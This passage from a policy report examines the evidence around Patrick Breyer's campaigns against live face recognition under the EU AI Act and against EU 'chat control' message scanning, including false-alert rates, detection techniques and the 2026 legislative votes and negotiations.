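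| 0.5% (Berlin test) | 500 | 8 | 98% |
| 0.1% (illustration) | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| 0.0003% (London, 2024–25) | 0.3 | 8 | 4% |

The Berlin rate comes from a test at Südkreuz station. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse*, the software wrongly flagged about one person in 200, equivalent to 600 false reports a day. At that rate, Breyer's figure is realistic if few wanted people pass by.

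London's rate of false alerts is far lower. From September 2024 to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, counted ten false alerts and made 962 arrests, so only about 1% of alerts can have been false. These are the force's own numbers, and they do not show how many wanted people the system missed. This matters because a stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more wanted people, as heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* explains. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is worrying even in such a small sample.

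London's results also depend on watchlists with thousands of names, which make a correct match more likely. A search for one abducted child could produce at most one correct match, but it would also leave fewer chances of a mistake, because the software would compare each passer-by with one face instead of thousands. Neither the Pirates' 99% nor London's 1% can therefore be applied directly to the searches that the AI Act allows.

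### Attacks prevented and arrests made

Breyer claimed that live face recognition had never prevented an attack or helped find a missing child. Supporters of the exceptions did not refute this in the June 2023 debate. Lenaers described what the technology could do but cited no case in which it had done so. *Impacts of the use of biometric and behavioural mass surveillance technologies*, a study the Greens/EFA group commissioned, also concluded that authorities had failed to produce evidence of effectiveness.

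A prevented attack is hard to prove, because nobody can be sure what the arrested person would have done. Terrorist attacks and abductions by strangers are also rare, so a few years of limited trials might produce no successes even if the system is useful. The lack of examples is weak evidence that the technology cannot help, but it is a good reason to doubt governments' claims that it is essential.

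London's 962 arrests make it harder to claim that the technology achieves nothing. In January 2025, an alert in south London led officers to a convicted sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order. Officers might have found some of the arrested people anyway, and the force has not published a comparison with areas that had no cameras. Many of the arrests were for offences that would not justify a live search under the AI Act.

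### Whether the exceptions have spread

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret them, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, none had announced any action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

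The first serious test came from Hungary, which Breyer had named as a danger in 2024. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that banned the Budapest Pride march, set fines of about €500 for taking part, and allowed the police to identify marchers by face recognition. Benifei called the plan illegal under the AI Act. Zsiros reports in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act* that the Commission said its legality depended on whether the police identified people live or afterwards.

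A live search for marchers would clearly have been illegal, because joining a banned march is not one of the listed crimes. The Act also counts a search after a short delay as real-time, and the guidelines treat a delay as significant only once the person has probably left the place. But police who waited until the next day would have fallen under the weaker rules for recorded footage, which did not yet apply. A very large crowd marched in June 2025, and the police later announced they would not fine participants.

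Hungary's plan supports Kolaja's warning about what a hostile government might do with such tools. It is weaker evidence for Breyer's claim that governments would use the exceptions as an "instruction manual", because Hungary went beyond what the exceptions allow.

The German state of Hesse offers a better example of that. It changed its police law in December 2024 to allow live face recognition, and its police began using it around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. The permitted purposes closely follow the AI Act's list and include searches for missing people, trafficking victims and people who pose a terrorist threat. The police need a court order. Hesse adopted the exceptions, as Breyer had predicted governments would, but it also adopted the safeguards, as the negotiators had promised. Another German law of 2024 went outside the list and allowed the asylum office to compare the faces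 of applicants who lacked valid passports with pictures on the internet.

Courts and other authorities have begun to interpret the conditions. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, a blog post by the Czech law firm Dostupný advokát, describes an early case in which the deciding authority considered whether the software worked and whether the place was open to the public.

The EU has since amended the Act through the digital omnibus, which added two prohibited practices from 2 December 2026, bringing the total to ten, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. As part of the package, the Commission also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, including the conditions on retrospective identification, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. During such a delay, only the older data protection rules and national law would govern police searches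 of recorded footage.

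## Breyer's campaign against the scanning of private messages

As the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur, Breyer was a negotiator on both of the message-scanning laws that critics call "chat control", whereas on the AI Act he had to persuade the negotiators. In December 2026, more than two years after he left Parliament, its negotiators were still defending the main demand he had worked for, that companies should search only suspects' messages and only with a judge's approval.

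### Two laws with one nickname

In December 2020 the EU's rules on confidential communications began to apply to messaging apps and webmail. Companies that had scanned messages for child sexual abuse material for years now risked breaking the law, and Facebook stopped scanning in the EU. The interim regulation of 2021, which Breyer calls "Chat Control 1.0", let providers resume scanning voluntarily. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo use it, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

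"Chat Control 2.0" is the permanent CSA Regulation. Under the Commission's May 2022 proposal, a court or an independent authority could order a provider to scan messages. Such a detection order could cover everyone who used the service, including people whose messages were end-to-end encrypted.

With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, only the sender's and the recipient's devices can decode a message. The company's servers carry it in scrambled form, so software there cannot check its contents. The alternative is client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a picture before the app encrypts it. In 2021 security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. A phone that can check pictures against one list can also check them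 against another, so its owner has to trust whoever controls the list.

### How the software finds abuse

The oldest technique looks for known images. Investigators or child-protection hotlines confirm that a picture shows abuse, and software turns it into a short code that barely changes if someone resizes the picture. The provider computes a code for each picture that users send and compares it with the codes of known images. Because the software only compares codes and doesn't have to interpret what a picture shows, it rarely confuses two pictures. The developers of PhotoDNA, the best-known program, put the chance of an unrelated picture matching at about one in 50 billion. But matching can't find a picture that no one has confirmed yet, such as a newly taken one.

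To find new images, providers use AI classifiers trained on examples of abuse and of harmless pictures. A classifier scores each picture, and the provider examines those that score above a threshold it chooses. The software has to estimate a person's age and distinguish abuse from a family's beach photo, which is much harder than recognising known images. In its 2022 impact assessment, the Commission cited a classifier by the American organisation Thorn that could be set so that 99.9% of the images it flagged showed abuse. At that setting, it missed a fifth of the abuse images in the test. The 99.9% figure also depends on the proportion of abuse images in the test. Such images are far rarer in ordinary chats, so a larger share of the alarms would be false, as with face recognition at a railway station.

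Detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, is even harder. The software looks for patterns in text, such as questions about age, requests for secrecy or attempts to move to another app. Teenagers flirting with each other write similar things, and the software often can't tell how old anyone is. The Commission cited an accuracy of 88% for Microsoft's tool and explained that reviewers would dismiss 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged. Even by the developer's own figure, reviewers would regularly read private conversations between innocent people.

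### Breyer's case

Breyer's position on message scanning is less absolute than his position on face recognition. He accepts that a provider may search a suspect's messages if a judge has approved it. The two positions are consistent because a provider can search one account without opening anyone else's, whereas a live camera has to process every face in view.

Breyer considers scanning harmful even when companies choose to do it. Meta or Google decides, and the people writing the messages have no say. "We must stop pretending that 'voluntary' mass surveillance is acceptable in a democracy," he said in November 2025. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, made the same objection a year later, according to Reuter. Von Raumer also wanted protection for lawyers' correspondence with their clients, which a scanner cannot recognise as privileged.

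Breyer also warns that false reports harm innocent people. In 2022 the New York Times described the case of a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software correctly detected a naked child and flagged the pictures, but it could not determine why he had taken them. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

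Finally, Breyer argues that other measures protect children better. In July 2026, quoted in B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026), he called for a move from the "false security" of scanning by large technology companies to targeted police work. He also favours safer default settings in apps and systematic searches of the public internet for abuse images. These measures would help, but they do not by themselves show that scanning is unnecessary, because governments could adopt all of them and still allow it. For example, ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups that wants detection, also welcomed the stronger criminal law against child sexual abuse that EU negotiators agreed on in June 2026.

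He also challenged the scanning on legal grounds. In 2021 he published an opinion he had commissioned from Ninon Colneric, a former judge at the EU's Court of Justice, who concluded that scanning everyone's messages was incompatible with the court's case law. In 2022 he sued Meta in Kiel over the scanning of private messages, but the suit did not end the practice. The Council's legal service gave him unexpected support in 2023, when it warned in a leaked opinion that the Commission's detection orders risked violating the essence of the right to privacy. The opinion dealt with compulsory orders and did not examine whether companies may scan by choice.

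### What he obtained in Parliament

Breyer voted against the interim regulation in July 2021, when Parliament approved it by 537 votes to 133. He lost again in April 2024, when Parliament extended the regulation to April 2026 by 469 votes to 112. He was much more successful on the permanent law, on which the civil liberties committee (LIBE) adopted its position on 14 November 2023 by 51 votes to 2, with one abstention. The rapporteur was Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP, who had defended security concerns in the AI Act debate five months earlier.

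| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Governments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory scanning | Could cover all users of a service | Only users or groups under suspicion, with a judge's approval | None, but the Commission must review the question within three years |
| Voluntary scanning | Ends | Ends | Becomes permanent |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

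Parliament also wanted detection orders to be temporary and a last resort, and wanted a new EU Centre to search publicly accessible content for known abuse images. It excluded grooming from the orders. Council of the EU (2026), a compromise text from the negotiations with Parliament, records that MEPs had also excluded audio communications.

The position drew only two votes against, so Breyer could not have been solely responsible for it. The EPP and the social democrats also supported it, and most of their members had voted for the interim regulation. But it contains almost everything he had asked for, and he had to concede little in return because he already accepted targeted orders.

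Kolaja and Peksa had a smaller formal role in these laws because LIBE led on both and neither MEP sat on it. The 2023 position never went to a vote of all MEPs either, because nobody objected to it in time. Gregorová, who succeeded Breyer as negotiator, argues that Parliament cannot give way because any text allowing mass surveillance would be illegal and fail in court (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Colneric's opinion supports her, but how judges would rule is still a prediction.

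### The case for scanning

A targeted search requires a suspect, and the police often have none until a provider reports an image. A child who lives with her abuser may never tell anyone. If he sends someone a picture of her, that message may be the only sign of the abuse outside the home. Unless the provider reports it, the police may have no reason to ask a judge to approve a search of his account.

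Breyer's alternatives only partly answer this. Undercover officers can find men who trade pictures in groups the officers have joined, and the EU Centre can find what people post publicly. Neither is likely to find a picture that one man sends privately to another. But matching known images will not find a new picture either. It can lead the police to someone who collects old images and also abuses a child, but to detect new abuse directly, providers need the less reliable classifiers.

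Supporters of scanning also dispute that matching amounts to surveillance. In November 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images and has them removed, described matching known images as effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. The software compares codes, and if nothing matches, nobody reads the message. This is a good argument for matching but a weaker one for grooming detection, where software has to analyse the conversation itself. But many child-protection groups want all three techniques. In December 2025 the children's rights network Eurochild quoted a coalition statement calling for a permanent legal basis for the voluntary detection of every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming.

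They also fear gaps in the law. After Facebook stopped scanning in December 2020, reports of abuse material from the EU fell by 58% within 18 weeks, according to NCMEC, the American clearing house that receives such reports. This drop is the best evidence that detection depends on legal permission. Because NCMEC counted reports, not rescues, the drop doesn't show how many children remained in danger.

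Spain's representative told the other governments in November 2026 that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. But TikTok is mainly a platform for public videos, and Parliament's plan for the EU Centre would cover public content without anyone scanning messages. The Commission's representative added that some providers do not search at scale throughout the EU because they are unsure of the law. Either side's version of a permanent regulation would remove that uncertainty.

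### What the figures count

Critics of scanning often cite German figures. In 2024 the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received about 205,700 reports, most of them through NCMEC, and found that about 48% described nothing criminal under German law. Breyer uses the 48% figure as evidence that scanning exposes innocent people's private messages on a large scale.

The BKA's figure does show that, but it is not the software's error rate. Nor does it contradict the figure of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, because a program can correctly match a picture that is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany. The BKA's figure also combines all the techniques, so it doesn't show whether matching or the classifiers caused most of the trouble.

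Irish police figures give a clearer breakdown of these outcomes. Of the 4,192 reports that Ireland received from NCMEC in 2020, officers confirmed abuse material in about 20% and classed about 11% as false positives. Most of the rest fell between the two. Quoting only the 20% can make scanning look nearly useless, while quoting only the 11% can make it look fairly accurate.

Supporters' figures are also limited, because the number of reports does not show how many led to a conviction or to the rescue of a child, and several reports can concern the same picture. Weighing the benefits of scanning against its harms would require following reports from the provider's software to the end of the police investigation, separately for each detection technique.

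The Commission has not managed to do this. In its first evaluation of the interim regulation, in 2023, it said the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether scanning was proportionate, though it saw no indication that it was disproportionate. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* reports that a representative of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft points out that the Commission's assessment still gives no clear answer on mass scanning. Both sides can use this uncertainty, but Breyer's side has the stronger argument, because under EU law those who want to restrict a right have to show that the restriction is necessary.

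Better data may come soon. Alexandersson (2026) writes in *Chat Control 2*, a post on a Swedish campaign blog that opposes scanning, that providers must publish the number of hits, their error rates and their false positives from 1 February 2027, and that the Commission must present its evaluation in February 2028.

### The rules lapse and return

By 2026 Breyer was a former MEP with a campaign website. The interim regulation was due to expire on 3 April, and the Commission had proposed extending it by two years. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, a blog entry that collects reactions, quotes a post in which Breyer described what happened in March. MEPs first rejected the automated assessment of unknown photos and chat texts by a majority of one. The amended proposal then failed in the final vote, and the regulation lapsed. According to B.T., children's organisations had called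 the prospect of a lapse "irresponsible" in a joint letter in March.

Breyer wrote that the exemption would expire "for good", but it was back within four months. In June, Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola of the EPP, asked governments to approve the bill that Parliament had rejected. Diplomats called this "without precedent", according to a Politico report quoted in the same blog entry. Breyer spoke of undemocratic backroom deals and announced the relaunch of the campaign site fightchatcontrol.eu in *“Double Threat” to Private Communications* (Breyer, 2026).

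Metsola's request led to the second reading. Opponents then needed 361 votes, a majority of all MEPs, to reject or amend the bill, so MEPs who stayed away in effect helped it pass.

According to Breyer (2026), in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, 314 MEPs voted to reject the measure on 9 July, 276 voted against rejection and 17 abstained. Rejection needed 361 votes, 47 more than it received, and more than 100 MEPs did not take part. An amendment to limit scanning to suspects identified by the judiciary also fell short of the threshold, with 322 votes for and 255 against. MEPs passed an amendment exempting encrypted communications.

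Other accounts support Breyer's on the essentials. B.T., citing the Danish broadcaster DR, also reported that a majority had opposed the extension but had not reached the threshold, which it gave as 360. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) confirms that the governments approved Parliament's amendments and adopted the law. The German news agency dpa, in a report carried by Rhein-Zeitung's *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»* (2026), wrote that Parliament had "voted for" the plan, which is misleading because most of those voting wanted to reject it. Breyer's talk of a procedural trick, however, leaves out that the EU treaties prescribe the threshold for every second reading. It was unusual, though, for the President of Parliament to help bring the bill back.

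The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028. Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026) lists Outlook, Gmail and Instagram among the services that providers may again scan. Breyer called the exemption for encrypted messages symbolic, because providers do not scan those anyway. He was probably too dismissive, since the exemption also stops providers from starting to scan such messages on people's phones under this law.

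### The stalled negotiations

The permanent law had meanwhile reached trilogue. After more than three years of disagreement, governments had given up compulsory scanning in November 2025, and they now wanted to make voluntary scanning by companies permanent. Parliament, although it had objected to mass surveillance, wanted scanning of suspects to be compulsory. Meister (2026), citing leaked documents in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described whether scanning should be voluntary or compulsory as the central dispute in June.

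The sixth trilogue, on 29 September, ended without a deal. Ireland, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2026, had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages, according to a post by Alexandersson on the Council's note. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some might accept safeguards such as later reviews and "search plans", in which a provider sets out what it intends to scan. But the Council insisted that no safeguard could prevent or delay voluntary scanning, as a judge's prior approval would.

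Governments also disagreed about what companies should look for. At least nine wanted to allow scanning for known images, new images and grooming, according to the German cable of 18 November. Several others wanted to leave out grooming, and some wanted to allow scanning for known images only. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. France also presented the exclusion of encrypted messages as a concession, and said Parliament should make one in return.

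Zarzalejos had reached compromises with Ireland, but the shadow rapporteurs, including Gregorová, refused to support the compromises. Rudl reported that Ireland therefore considered taking the matter to the leaders of Parliament's political groups. Gregorová said she was worried about the attempt to bypass the negotiators. Ireland denied contacting the leaders.

At the end of November, a leaked Irish proposal reopened the question of encryption, which negotiators had provisionally settled. According to the German Bar Association, Ireland wanted to drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, a change that could allow client-side scanning. The proposal also combined permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Reuter reported that Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called it ridiculous to offer mass surveillance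 plus further measures as a compromise between the two.

The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a new negotiating mandate on 2 December. The day before, Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, predicted that they would approve it and publicised an open letter from nearly 600 scientists against indiscriminate scanning. The IWF, by contrast, told the Irish government that children's safety online was at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay", according to O’Keeffe (2026) in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

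The ambassadors met as planned. Reuter, writing late that afternoon, did not report the outcome and thought a deal at the trilogue on 8 December was far from certain. If the trilogue fails, voluntary scanning can continue until April 2028 under the renewed interim rules. This weakens the argument that children will lose protection immediately without an agreement. It also gives the governments less reason to accept Parliament's terms, since the interim rules already allow most of what they want to make permanent.
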